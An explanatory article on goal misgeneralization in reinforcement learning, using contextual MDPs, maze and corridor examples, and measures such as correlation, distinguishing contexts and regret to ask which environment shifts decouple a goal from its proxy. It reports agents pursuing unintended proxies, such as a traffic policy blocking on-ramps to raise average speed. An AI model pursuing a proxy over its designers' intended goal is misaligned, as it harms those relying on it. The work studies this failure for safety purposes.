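# Which kinds of environment shift decouple a goal from its proxy in contextual Markov decision processes

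## Contextual decision processes, goals and proxies

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent, usually a neural network, to make a series of decisions. The agent acts, its environment changes in response, and a number called the reward measures how well the agent is doing. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time.

Deployed agents often face environments that differ from the ones they trained in. Some stop working, while others skilfully pursue an objective their designers did not intend, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralization. This can happen when a simpler objective, the proxy, rewards much the same behaviour as the intended goal during training, so the training data give little reason to favour one over the other. Whether the two still reward similar behaviour at deployment depends on what has changed in the environment.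 A contextual Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical description of a family of related environments. We can use it to classify these changes and ask which kinds decouple the goal from its proxy.

### One maze

A simulated mouse has to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is always in the upper right corner. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on mazes like this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A Markov decision process, or MDP, describes the mouse's situation in five parts. The *state* is everything that matters about the maze at one moment, namely where the walls, the cheese and the mouse are. The *actions* are steps up, down, left and right. The *transition function* T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The *start distribution* gives the probability of each initial state. The *reward function*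 R is 1 when the mouse reaches the cheese, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the next state doesn't depend on how the mouse got there.

A *policy*, written π, maps what the mouse observes to what it does, possibly with some randomness. The usual way to compare policies is to score each episode by its discounted return, the sum over time steps t of γ^t R(s_t), where s_t is the state after t moves and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, cheese ten moves away is worth 0.9^10, or about 0.35, and cheese reached by a twenty-move detour is worth about 0.12. Discounting therefore favors short routes, even though the reward for the cheese is always the same. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

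Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that the MDP is a simplification, since it assumes that the agent's observation reveals the state of the environment. A partially observable MDP drops this assumption and adds an observation function, φ, which maps the true state to what the agent sees. For the mouse, the observation might be a picture of the maze, or only of the nearby squares.

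### A family of mazes

An agent that trains in one maze can simply memorise a list of moves. Researchers therefore train on many, often with a program that generates a new level from a random seed. In Procgen, a widely used suite of such video games, the standard protocol is to train on 200 seeds and test on the full range. To describe a collection of this sort, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define a CMDP as a tuple of nine parts:

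(S', A, O, R, T, C, φ, p(s'|c), p(c))

- S' is the set of underlying states, here the possible arrangements of mouse, cheese and walls.
- A is the set of actions, the same in every maze.
- O is the set of possible observations.
- R is the reward function. In the general definition it may depend on both the underlying state and the context.
- T is the transition function, which may also depend on the context.
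- C is the set of contexts. A context c is the seed or parameter vector that picks out one maze.
- φ is the observation function, from underlying state and context to observation.
- p(s'|c) is the distribution of initial underlying states in context c.
- p(c) is the context distribution, which says how often each maze comes up.

An episode begins with a draw of c from p(c), then a draw of the first underlying state from p(s'|c). After that, the mouse acts as it would in any single maze. The full state is the pair of underlying state and context, and T must give probability zero to any transition that changes c, so the context stays fixed until the episode ends. The definition doesn't specify whether the agent observes the context. For example, the mouse might see a picture of its maze but not the seed that generated it.

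Ordinary chance, such as the mouse sliding on one step in ten, is part of T, not the context c. But if the floor is more slippery in some mazes than in others, how slippery it is is part of c.

*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) introduced a hidden static parameter, the context, that selects one MDP from a set with shared states and actions. The paper was motivated by websites whose visitors respond differently according to age, gender or device. It kept the context out of the state because including it would produce separate chains of states that never connect and obscure what the chains have in common. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) included the context in the state, as a component that remains constant through the episode while another may vary. Kirk and colleagues later built on that form and allowed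 training and testing distributions to differ in arbitrary ways, whereas Ghosh and colleagues had considered only the step from a sample of contexts to the full set.

Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, criticizes the fixed-context rule, arguing that real conditions change while an agent is acting, as when a battery drains or a robot steps off a paved path onto grass. Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, relax the rule in training, for instance by changing the length of a pole while the agent is trying to balance it, but they still evaluate every policy under static contexts. The rule probably does little to limit the study of goals and proxies, because anything that changes during an episode can go into the underlying state, with T describing how it changes.

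Kirk and colleagues formalize generalization in a CMDP as *zero-shot policy transfer*. The problem uses two sets of contexts, C_train and C_test, both subsets of C. Restricting the CMDP to either set means discarding the other contexts and rescaling p(c) so that the remaining probabilities sum to one. The agent learns from a limited amount of interaction with the training contexts and is then scored on its expected return in the testing contexts, without further training. It may use its memory of the current episode, so a mouse may explore before committing to a route. In the running example, C_train contains mazes with cheese in the upper right corner, and C_test contains mazes with cheese anywhere.

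Treating training and deployment as two disjoint sets of contexts is slightly too coarse for what follows. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), a mouse trains in mazes where the cheese is usually in one corner but occasionally elsewhere. The paper describes training and deployment as two probability distributions over the same contexts, which it calls levels. Disjoint sets are the special case in which some probabilities are zero. A shift is the change from the training distribution to the deployment distribution, and we can describe it by how much probability moves and to which contexts.

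Researchers also use the formalism well outside the study of goals. *NASimJax* (2026) applies a version of it to agents that learn penetration testing, the probing of computer networks for weaknesses. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, use Kirk and colleagues' tuple and divide the context into behavioural rules and physical layout. They trained models to predict the effects of actions in one room of a four-room grid, then tested them in the other rooms with the rules unchanged. Prediction error rose when the input gave global coordinates, but stayed much more stable when it gave distances to nearby obstacles. How large a change of maze is for the agent therefore depends partly on φ.

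### Where a shift enters

A *start-state shift* acts through p(s'|c). The new mazes have the cheese in the lower left corner, or two pieces of cheese, or a mouse that begins somewhere unusual. Benchmarks offer this kind of variation most often. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogue, 42 vary the state in this sense, 29 vary observations and 19 vary dynamics, with only one varying dynamics alone. Experiments tend to follow the available benchmarks, so the evidence is probably lopsided in the same way.

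In a *dynamics shift*, T changes, so the mouse's actions have different consequences. For example, the floor might turn to ice, or the controls might reverse so that "left" moves the mouse right. Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, call this reversal actuator inversion and compare it to a borrowed laptop whose trackpad scrolls the wrong way. A dynamics shift also occurs if a cat in the maze used to sleep and now chases the mouse, because the model has only one learning agent and every other character's behaviour is part of how the environment responds.

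An *observation shift* changes only φ. The maze, the cheese and the effects of each step stay the same, but the picture may be recoloured, dimmed or turned upside down.

*Reward-irrelevant context features* are harder to classify because they have no element of their own in the tuple. Suppose the context sets the colour of a lamp in the maze, and R does not depend on the lamp. The colour must still enter through the start state, the transitions or the observations, so this category overlaps with the other three. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) uses a strict version, in which the hidden state is split into a task-relevant part and a noise part. The noise evolves independently of the agent's actions and of the task-relevant part, and has no effect on reward. The lamp's colour could meet all these conditions and still affect the behaviour of a mouse that had learned to walk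 towards red light.

How a shift is classified also depends on what the underlying state includes. Adding a wall is a start-state shift if the state includes the walls, and a dynamics shift if they are represented only in the transition function T.

### What the shift leaves alone

Throughout, the intended reward is a fixed function of the underlying state, so R((s', c)) = R'(s') for every underlying state s' and context c. For example, reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1 wherever the cheese is and whatever the maze looks like. A shift can therefore change where the mouse should go without changing what its designers want. This requires the position of the cheese to be part of s'. If only the context recorded it, the reward would have to depend on c, and moving the cheese would count as a change of goal.

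Kirk and colleagues write the same equation when they discuss transfer from simulation to the real world, where they expect the context to affect most things but not the reward. Benad and colleagues also hold the reward fixed, as does *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Röder, Benad and colleagues, 2025). *When to ASK* (2026) uses nearly the same tuple but defines reward on observations, so repainting the maze could in principle change what the mouse is supposed to do.

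In their survey, Kirk and colleagues classify reward variation separately from state, dynamics and observation variation. It appears in 20 of the 55 environments and never on its own. Unlike with the other kinds, the agent often needs some indication of the current goal, as a self-driving car needs a destination. Biedenkapp gives a minimal case with two actions and two contexts, in which action 1 earns the reward in context 0 and action 0 earns it in context 1. An agent that cannot see the context cannot know which action to take, so its failures come from missing information and would be poor evidence about which goal it had learned. Holding the reward fixed across contexts rules out this explanation for failure.

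### Goals, proxies and two ways to fail

Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat a goal and its proxy as two reward functions on the same family of environments. The intended goal R rewards the mouse for reaching the cheese, and the proxy R̃ rewards it for reaching the upper right corner. In the training mazes, any route that is best under one reward function is also best under the other.

Suppose the cheese is now moved to the lower left. The mouse may still go and get it, which is the intended behaviour. It may instead run an efficient route to the empty upper right corner. This is goal misgeneralization, because the mouse still acts competently but pursues the proxy. Or it may bump into walls and go in circles, which is a capability failure, because it no longer acts competently towards any goal. "Pursues" here describes behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) state in *Goal Misgeneralization*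 that a model can have a goal in this sense without representing it internally or desiring to achieve it.

Shah and colleagues produced both kinds of failure in one agent. It had to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a simulated 3D world, and in training it had a partner bot that knew the order. When they flipped the agent's view vertically, an observation shift, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, a dynamics shift, the agent still avoided obstacles as well as before, but it followed the bot and kept incurring penalties, even though it could observe its past reward. One agent isn't enough to establish which shift causes which failure, but the type of failure evidently can depend on the shift. The competent failure was also worse, because following the bad partner earned a large negative reward,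 while standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

The informal definition has been fairly stable. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, still describe an agent that performs competently but pursues unintended goals on inputs unlike those in training. Researchers disagree on some details. Langosco and colleagues require goal-directed behaviour together with low reward, while Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that Langosco and colleagues never define what counts as low.

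Goal misgeneralization is a property of a trained policy, whereas decoupling is a property of the environments and the two reward functions, so one can in principle establish it with formal tests before training anything. Call a context *distinguishing* if some behaviour that is optimal for the proxy there is suboptimal for the goal. A shift *decouples* goal and proxy when it moves probability from contexts where pursuing the proxy also serves the goal to distinguishing ones. For example, if the goal is to reach cheese and the proxy is to reach a corner, a mouse that has learned to look for cheese will cope with such a shift if its skills carry over, but a mouse that has learned to look for the corner may go unnoticed while goal and proxy stay coupled.

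The answer also depends on the proxy. Moving the cheese decouples the goal from "go to the upper right corner", but decoupling it from "go to the yellow object" takes a different shift, such as adding a yellow ball to the maze.

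## How to tell whether a shift has decoupled goal and proxy

We can check whether a shift has decoupled a goal from its proxy in at least three ways. We can measure how strongly the two rewards correlate over the states a policy visits. We can check, in each context, whether every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the goal. Or we can calculate the regret of pursuing the proxy, meaning how much return on the goal we lose by doing so. The three checks often agree, but they can disagree even in a corridor with six cells.

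### A mouse in a corridor

The cells are numbered 0 to 5 from left to right. The mouse starts in cell 1, and on each move it can step left, step right or stay. The goal R gives a reward of 1 when the mouse reaches a piece of cheese, which it then eats. The proxy R̃ gives a reward of 1 the first time the mouse reaches cell 5. An episode lasts 20 moves whether or not the mouse has eaten, and the discount factor is again 0.9.

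If the cheese is in cell 5, the goal and proxy rewards coincide. If it is in cell 3, they never arrive together, because the goal reward comes in cell 3 and the proxy reward in cell 5. But the quickest way to cell 5 passes through cell 3, so every proxy-optimal policy starts with four steps to the right and collects the cheese on the second step, as early as possible. Its return on the goal is 0.81, the highest available.

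If the cheese is instead in cell 0, behind the mouse, a proxy-optimal policy still starts with four steps to the right. After that, no proxy reward is left, so the mouse can do anything with its other 16 moves and remain proxy-optimal. If it stays in cell 5, it misses the cheese and gets 0, when it could have got 0.9. If it turns round at once, it reaches the cheese on move nine and gets 0.39.

### Correlation between the rewards

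Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a proxy by correlation. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and its occupancy, which is how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. R̃ is an r-correlated proxy for R if the two rewards have a correlation of r > 0 over state-action pairs drawn from that occupancy. They argue that designers choose proxies in roughly this way, by imagining typical behaviour and picking something that tracks the objective within it. (A changed correlation between two features of the context, such as the cheese's position and the colour of the walls, is a separate matter.)

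In the corridor, we can compute the correlation over the five states from cell 1 to cell 5, counting each once. The table adds a third context, with one piece of cheese in cell 0 and another in cell 5.

| Cheese in | Correlation along the route to cell 5 | Is every proxy-optimal policy goal-optimal? | Regret of proxy-optimal policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| cell 3 | −0.25 | yes | 0 |
| cell 0 | undefined, as the goal reward is always 0 | no | 0.51 to 0.90 |
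| cells 0 and 5 | 1 | no | 0.39 to 0.78 |

State-by-state correlation is neither necessary nor sufficient for goal and proxy to be coupled. The mouse can pursue the proxy without doing worse on the goal when the cheese is in cell 3, even though the correlation is negative. With cheese at both ends the correlation is perfect, but the mouse should have gone left first.

The goal and proxy rewards don't have to be correlated step by step for the two to stay coupled, because a return adds up rewards over a whole episode, and the two rewards can come at different points on the same route. Part of this problem can be solved by removing differences due to potential shaping. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s', where Φ is any function of states. This changes the reward at almost every step without changing which policies are optimal. *STARC* (2023) describes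 a measure called EPIC that removes such differences and then computes the distance √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the Pearson correlation. Rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling have distance 0. But EPIC doesn't solve the problem in the case of cell 3, because a mouse that stops there for good is optimal for the goal and earns nothing on the proxy, so the two rewards differ by more than shaping.

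Correlation isn't sufficient because it covers only the states that the policy visits, and in the third context the mouse never sees what cell 0 is worth. *Correlated Proxies* shows the same problem on a larger scale. In a traffic simulator, average speed correlates with short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as humans do. A policy trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so the highway kept moving while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,300 under the base policy to about −57,000. In all five environments Laidlaw and colleagues tried, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising the proxy without restraint left the true reward below where it started.

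They also prove how far the correlation can be trusted. Write J(π, R) for the normalized return of policy π under R, π_b for the base policy, and σ for the standard deviation of each reward under π_b. Then

[J(π, R) − J(π_b, R)] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · ( [J(π, R̃) − J(π_b, R̃)] / σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

where χ² measures how far the occupancy of π has moved from that of π_b. Gains on the proxy guarantee gains on the goal only while the last term stays small, and the bound doesn't apply at all to a policy that visits states the base policy never visits. The theorem concerns a change of policy in a fixed environment. A change of context can do similar damage with the policy held fixed, since the same policy may then pass through different states.

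### Distinguishing contexts

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare optimal policies instead. Let V^R(π; c) be the expected return of policy π in context c under reward R. A context is *non-distinguishing* if

argmax_π V^R̃(π; c) ⊆ argmax_π V^R(π; c),

that is, if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the goal. For a constant C ≥ 0, a context is *possibly proxy C-distinguishing*, or C-distinguishing for short, if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best return on the goal by more than C.

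The corridor with cheese in cell 3 is non-distinguishing, while the corridor with cheese only in cell 0 is C-distinguishing for every C below 0.9. Every context belongs to one of these two classes when C is 0, but some belong to neither when C is larger. At C = 0.95, for instance, the corridor with cheese only in cell 0 is in neither class.

The definition requires every proxy-optimal policy to be goal-optimal, but not the reverse. This asymmetry reflects what training can correct. In a non-distinguishing context, a policy that pursues the proxy optimally already gets the highest possible reward, so there is no training signal against it. This is true even if some goal-optimal policy does badly on the proxy, as the mouse that stops in cell 3 does.

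*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a symmetric version of the criterion. It calls a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. The paper uses this definition to show that a training method with no preference among policies that are optimal in training may produce one that pursues the wrong objective elsewhere. By this definition, the corridor with cheese in cell 3 is not ambiguous, even though training there could never correct a mouse that heads for cell 5. The asymmetric version therefore seems better for identifying which shifts decouple goal from proxy.

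The word "possibly" is there because one bad proxy-optimal policy is enough, and training may produce a harmless one instead. Changing when the episode ends gives a simple example. In the mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, the episode ends once the mouse gets the cheese. If we apply that rule to the corridor with cheese in cell 3, the mouse can never get past the cheese to cell 5. Every policy then scores 0 on the proxy, so every policy is proxy-optimal, including one that walks straight to the cheese and one that stays in cell 1 for the whole episode. The context has become distinguishing, although only the rule for ending the episode has changed.

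Their full classification of mazes, where the proxy is to reach the top left corner, has a few more cases of this sort:

- If the cheese is in the corner, the maze is non-distinguishing. This holds even when walls cut the corner off, since every policy then scores 0 on both rewards.
- If the cheese is elsewhere and the mouse can reach it, the maze is distinguishing. Either the mouse can reach the corner without touching the cheese, and may stay there until time runs out, or it can't, and every policy is proxy-optimal.
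- If the cheese is elsewhere but walled off, the maze is non-distinguishing, because no policy can earn any reward on the goal.

### From contexts to shifts

In a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, the probability of C-distinguishing contexts rises from α in training to β in deployment, where 0 ≤ α < β ≤ 1. Both distributions put their remaining probability on non-distinguishing contexts. The worrying case, α near 0 and β near 1, is the starting point for the paper's theorems on which training objectives permit goal misgeneralization.

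Suppose the cheese is in cell 3 in 98% of training episodes and in cell 0 in the other 2%, but is in cell 0 in 90% of deployment episodes. Then α is 0.02 and β is 0.9. A mouse that always runs to cell 5 and stays there has an average regret of 0.018 in training, which would be easy to overlook, and 0.81 at deployment.

These numbers can differ a lot from how large a shift looks. Suppose instead that the cheese is always in cell 5 during training, and at deployment is equally likely to be in cell 0, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The cheese is then in a new place four times out of five, but β is only 0.2, because cell 0 is the only position off the mouse's route. If the cheese moves from cell 5 to cell 3 every time, β is 0, and the shift has separated the two rewards completely without decoupling goal from proxy. To tell whether a shift decouples them, one therefore has to know where the cheese goes relative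 to the routes that the proxy favours, as well as that it moves.

### Regret

Comparing sets of optimal policies gives a yes or a no. Regret gives a size. The regret of a policy π in context c is

G^R(π; c) = max_π' V^R(π'; c) − V^R(π; c).

A context is non-distinguishing exactly when every proxy-optimal policy has zero regret, and C-distinguishing exactly when the highest regret among them exceeds C. One could also look at the lowest regret, and Friedl and colleagues do something close to this. They call two objectives substantially divergent if, under some shift, *all* policies that maximise the wrong one are very suboptimal for the right one. With cheese in cell 0, a mouse that pursues the proxy optimally has a regret of at least 0.51, if it turns straight round, and could have as much as 0.90, if it stays in cell 5. Their definition sets no threshold for "very" suboptimal, so it doesn't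 settle whether 0.51 is enough.

Regret doesn't always indicate decoupling, because it can also come from missing information. Suppose the cheese is in cell 0 or cell 3 with equal probability and the mouse can't see which. Its best plan is to check cell 0 and then go right, which earns 0.778 on average. A mouse that knew where the cheese was would average 0.855, so 0.077 of regret is unavoidable, whatever the mouse's goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this irreducible regret and subtract it when they extend their results to agents that can't observe the context. Regret needs the same correction when it is used to detect a wrong goal.

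The other weakness of regret is that it measures distance from the best outcome, and falling short of the best need not do any harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* instead compares performance with the *baseline value*, which is what the environment would be worth by the designer's standards if nobody deployed the agent. Only performance below that level counts as detrimental. With cheese at both ends of the corridor, a mouse that runs to cell 5 and stays there has a regret of 0.78, but it has still collected cheese worth 0.66 that would otherwise have gone uneaten. Laidlaw and colleagues use the base policy as their threshold, which partly addresses this, but a base policy can itself be good, so doing worse than it isn't necessarily harmful either. Regret is adequate for deciding whether a shift has decoupled goal and proxy, but it is a poor measure of how bad the result is.

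### Wrong goal or lost skill

Whether a trained agent misgeneralizes after a decoupling shift is a further question. Langosco and colleagues give two conditions that they consider necessary:

1. The training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust capabilities rather than memorise a list of moves.
2. There must be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training and correlates much less, or negatively, in the new environment.

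They add that the two together are not sufficient, since the agent may still learn the intended goal. They expect the agent to learn a proxy instead when the proxy relies on simpler features than the goal does or offers reward more often.

The corridor example suggests a small correction to the second condition. A mouse trained only with cheese in cell 3 could learn to run to cell 5 and still earn the full return, even though the two rewards never coincide. Langosco and colleagues derive the condition from the fact that the agent achieves high reward in training. That argument requires only that pursuing the proxy earns a high *return* on the goal in training, not that the rewards match state by state. On this reading, the condition is close to requiring a small α and a large β.

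One test for separating goal misgeneralization from capability failure comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The test is whether a system's behavior is better explained by its mechanism or by its beliefs and desires, a distinction that goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Newtonian physics predicts a falling stone's motion better than "it wants to reach the ground", which doesn't explain the shape of the stone's path. For a strong Go program, "it wants to win" is a far shorter explanation than a list of its weights. A thermostat is borderline because both explanations are about equally simple.

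The test uses Bayes' rule to estimate whether a system is a device or an agent. A *device* is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An *agent* picks good actions for some reward function, with occasional mistakes. Averaging the probability of the observed trajectory τ over a set of devices gives p_dev(τ), and averaging it over agents with different goals gives p_agt(τ). If the system is equally likely beforehand to be a device or an agent, the probability that it is an agent, given τ, is p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)). Langosco and colleagues count a policy as goal-directed if p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average in the new environment. The same calculation gives a probability for each candidate goal, which can indicate the goal the agent is pursuing.

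The experiment used a gridworld of 20 by 20 cells. The possible goals were every accessible square and the true goal's current position, all equally likely beforehand. The devices chose each move according to the kind of cell directly ahead, such as a wall or an empty cell. The results for four kinds of trajectory follow, and a lower negative log-probability means a better explanation.

| Case | Behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
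|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | shortest path to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | shortest path to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | random moves from a new start, unless it happens on the memorised path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

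The test clearly identifies the capability failure. The misgeneralizing and robust policies look equally goal-directed, so the requirement of low reward is needed to tell them apart. The researchers generated all four kinds of trajectory with simple rules rather than trained networks, so the experiment shows only that the definition sorts clean examples correctly. Trained agents can be messier, for instance by heading for the wrong place and getting stuck on the way.

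Langosco and colleagues raise several objections to the test. It needs a prior over goals, and a useful one is generally hard to define. In the gridworld one can list every square, but it is much less obvious what to list for a video game. If the list omits the agent's actual goal, its behaviour may look like that of a device, and the test would then classify a goal misgeneralization as a capability failure. The test also involves working out good behaviour for every goal on the list, which is feasible only in small environments. The framework also doesn't fit systems of several agents well. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer's prior knowledge and limited computing power, so two observers could reasonably disagree about the same trajectory.

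In their larger experiments, with agents that play video games, Langosco and colleagues watched what the agents did and proposed a goal that would explain it, rather than computing these probabilities. They reasoned that a plausible proxy was enough for their purposes. This is probably the only practical option in most cases, but several proxies could explain the same behaviour.

Other definitions avoid the two mixtures. Shah and colleagues provisionally count a model as capable of a task in a new setting if it can become good at the task there with little further training compared with learning it from scratch. This requires no prior over goals, but it does require access to the model and more training. A simpler definition uses a set of tasks, each with its own measure of success. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system trained to pursue one of these tasks does better at another in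 the new setting. To count as capable pursuit, success at that other task must also be well above success at most of the rest. Success rates are easy to collect, but somebody still has to write the list of tasks, and the result is only informative in distinguishing contexts. If the cheese is in cell 3, for example, a mouse that runs to cell 5 succeeds at both tasks every time.

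## What can be proved about start-state shifts

Suppose only the start state changes, while the effects of actions and the mouse's view stay the same. If training episodes can start in every possible state, and every proxy-optimal policy is also exactly goal-optimal, then no new distribution of start states can decouple the goal from the proxy. Real start-state shifts decouple them because training usually omits some start states or makes them so rare that mistakes from them barely reduce the mouse's average training reward.

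### Changing how often each start occurs

Take a finite set of states, a fixed transition function and a discount factor below 1, and let the policy see the state. "State" here means the full state, including the context. It also has to include anything else that affects what comes next, such as whether the mouse has already eaten the cheese and how many moves it has left. Write μ for the distribution of starts in training, ν for the distribution at deployment, and V^R(π; μ) for the expected return of policy π when starts follow μ. The claim is that if μ(s) > 0 for every state s, and

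argmax_π V^R̃(π; μ) ⊆ argmax_π V^R(π; μ),

then the same inclusion holds with ν in place of μ, whatever ν is.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contains the closest published statement, a remark that two reward functions with the same optimal policies still have the same optimal policies as each other after the start distribution changes. Coupling requires only a one-way inclusion between the sets of optimal policies, and the preservation of that inclusion follows from the definitions in a few steps.

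The derivation uses the standard fact that every finite discounted problem has a policy that is optimal from all states. Doing as well as possible from one start state therefore never requires doing worse from another, so a policy is optimal for μ exactly when it is optimal from each state in which μ can start an episode. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (Xiao, 2022) also relies on the existence of such a policy.

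1. Let π be any policy that is proxy-optimal from the deployment starts. It may do anything at all in states that it never visits from those starts.
2. In those unvisited states, replace its behaviour with that of a policy that is proxy-optimal from everywhere. Call the result π⁺.
3. π⁺ is proxy-optimal from every state. Where π does go, it must already be acting optimally for the proxy, or a better continuation would have raised its return. So π⁺ takes a proxy-optimal action in every state, which is enough in a finite discounted problem.
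4. π⁺ is therefore proxy-optimal in training and, by assumption, goal-optimal in training. Since training starts cover every state, π⁺ is goal-optimal from every state.
5. From the deployment starts, π and π⁺ behave identically. So π is goal-optimal there too.

Only step 4 uses coverage, and for that step it is enough that each deployment start is either a training start or a state that proxy-optimal behaviour can reach from one. Reachable states count because some proxy-optimal policy takes every proxy-optimal action with positive probability. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls such a policy maximally supportive. By assumption this policy is also goal-optimal, which it couldn't be if any action it took on the way from a training start were suboptimal for the goal. Starting the mouse partway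 along its usual route therefore can't decouple the goal from the proxy.

The premise is hard to satisfy with full coverage, because it requires goal and proxy to agree from every state of every maze. It fails if the cheese in even one maze is placed so that they disagree from some state. The contrapositive is probably more useful. If a start-state shift decouples goal from proxy, then either deployment includes starts that training didn't cover, or goal and proxy already disagreed from some training starts and the shift made those starts more common.

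### Starts that training leaves out

In the six-cell corridor, the proxy rewards the mouse for reaching cell 5. If the cheese is always in cell 3 and the mouse always starts in cell 1 during training, the goal and proxy are coupled because the mouse must pass the cheese to reach cell 5. If the mouse instead starts in cell 4 and the cheese stays in cell 3, a proxy-optimal mouse steps right into cell 5 and may stay there without ever reaching the cheese. Its regret can then be as high as 0.9.

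The mouse could never have got into this situation in training, since it can't pass cell 3 without eating the cheese. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, call a state *reachable* if some sequence of actions leads to it from a training start with positive probability. No action leads out of the set of reachable states, so a policy that is optimal from all of them is also optimal in any test that starts in one of them, even if the policy is a lookup table with no ability to generalise. In later work, the same group calls a context reachable if its starting state is reachable.

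Moving the cheese usually produces an unreachable context. The context stays fixed within an episode, so a mouse that trains only with cheese in the upper right corner can explore every square of every maze without seeing cheese anywhere else. If the mouse could push the cheese, some other positions would be reachable. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explore-Go* that an agent can learn to react correctly in all reachable states and still do arbitrarily badly in unreachable ones.

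Skalse and colleagues obtain a related result for reward learning, where an algorithm infers a reward function from behaviour. They ask which reward functions are consistent with the trajectories of an optimal policy, given unlimited data. In states that the policy never visits, the reward can take almost any value, as long as it doesn't make leaving the usual route worthwhile. A large reward just off the route must therefore be offset by a penalty for stepping towards it. Rewards in unreachable states are completely unconstrained, because no step leads there. Perfect demonstrations in mazes with cheese in the corner are therefore consistent with a reward for cheese, a reward for corners, and a reward only for cheese in corners. They conclude that if the reachable states at deployment are very different, what the algorithm has learned will depend mostly on its inductive bias, its built-in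 preference for some solutions over others.

A state can also be reachable but never visited. If the episode in the same corridor is cut from 20 moves to 3 and the mouse starts in cell 1 as usual, it can't reach cell 5. Every policy is then proxy-optimal, including one that stays put and gives up cheese worth 0.81. The training mouse could have reached cell 1 with 3 moves left by staying there for the first 17, but a mouse that pursues either reward well never would. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes how agents stop visiting reachable states in practice. An agent tries many actions early in training, then settles on one policy and repeatedly sees the same few trajectories. It can pick up habits that work only on those trajectories and fail when a change in the environment forces it off them. The preservation result therefore needs training starts, or proxy-optimal behaviour,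 to cover the new starts, even when all of them are reachable.

Exploration can help with this second kind of gap. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer trained agents from 40 starts in a grid of four rooms, where a new start is reachable only if its doorways and goal location match those of a training start. The agents that explored for longer were optimal in a larger fraction of reachable states, with little change in training performance, and did better from new reachable starts. They also did better when the doorways were in new places, which the theory doesn't guarantee. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) began each training episode with a period of pure exploration and treated the state where it ended as the start. With 200 training contexts in a similar environment, this improved performance in 200 unreachable ones. But another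 method that covered more of the environment generalised worse, apparently because its estimates of future reward were less accurate.

These experiments measure return, so they don't separate a wrong goal from a lack of skill. Exploration is also likely to help less with a proxy than with a lack of skill. If the cheese is always in the corner, heading for the corner is right from every reachable square. Starting the mouse in more places makes it better at finding the corner, but gives it no evidence that it should be looking for cheese.

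### Training that is only approximately optimal

Suppose training does include the awkward starts, but rarely. An exactly optimal policy still has to get them right, however rare they are, but a policy that is only close to optimal can get them wrong.

How much this matters depends on how much more common those starts become. Regret is never negative, so for any policy π,

G^R(π; ν) ≤ max_s [ν(s) / μ(s)] · G^R(π; μ).

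Xiao calls the ratio the distribution mismatch, and it is finite only if the training starts include all the deployment starts. In the mouse example, if the cheese is in cell 0 instead of cell 3 in 1% of training episodes and in every deployment episode, the mismatch is 100. The regret of the mouse that always runs to cell 5 and stays there rises from 0.009 in training to 0.9 in deployment, so the bound is exact in this case.

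Rare starts can also make a near-optimal policy harder to find. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) study algorithms that improve a policy by small steps in the direction that raises its return. For one of the simplest, their bound on the number of steps grows with the square of a similar mismatch, which compares how often an optimal policy visits each state with how often training starts there. They prove that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable for methods that use only this kind of gradient information, even if they compute the gradient exactly. A more sophisticated algorithm, natural policy gradient, has a bound with no mismatch term. So the difficulty comes partly from the choice of algorithm, at least in small problems where the policy has a separate entry for every state.

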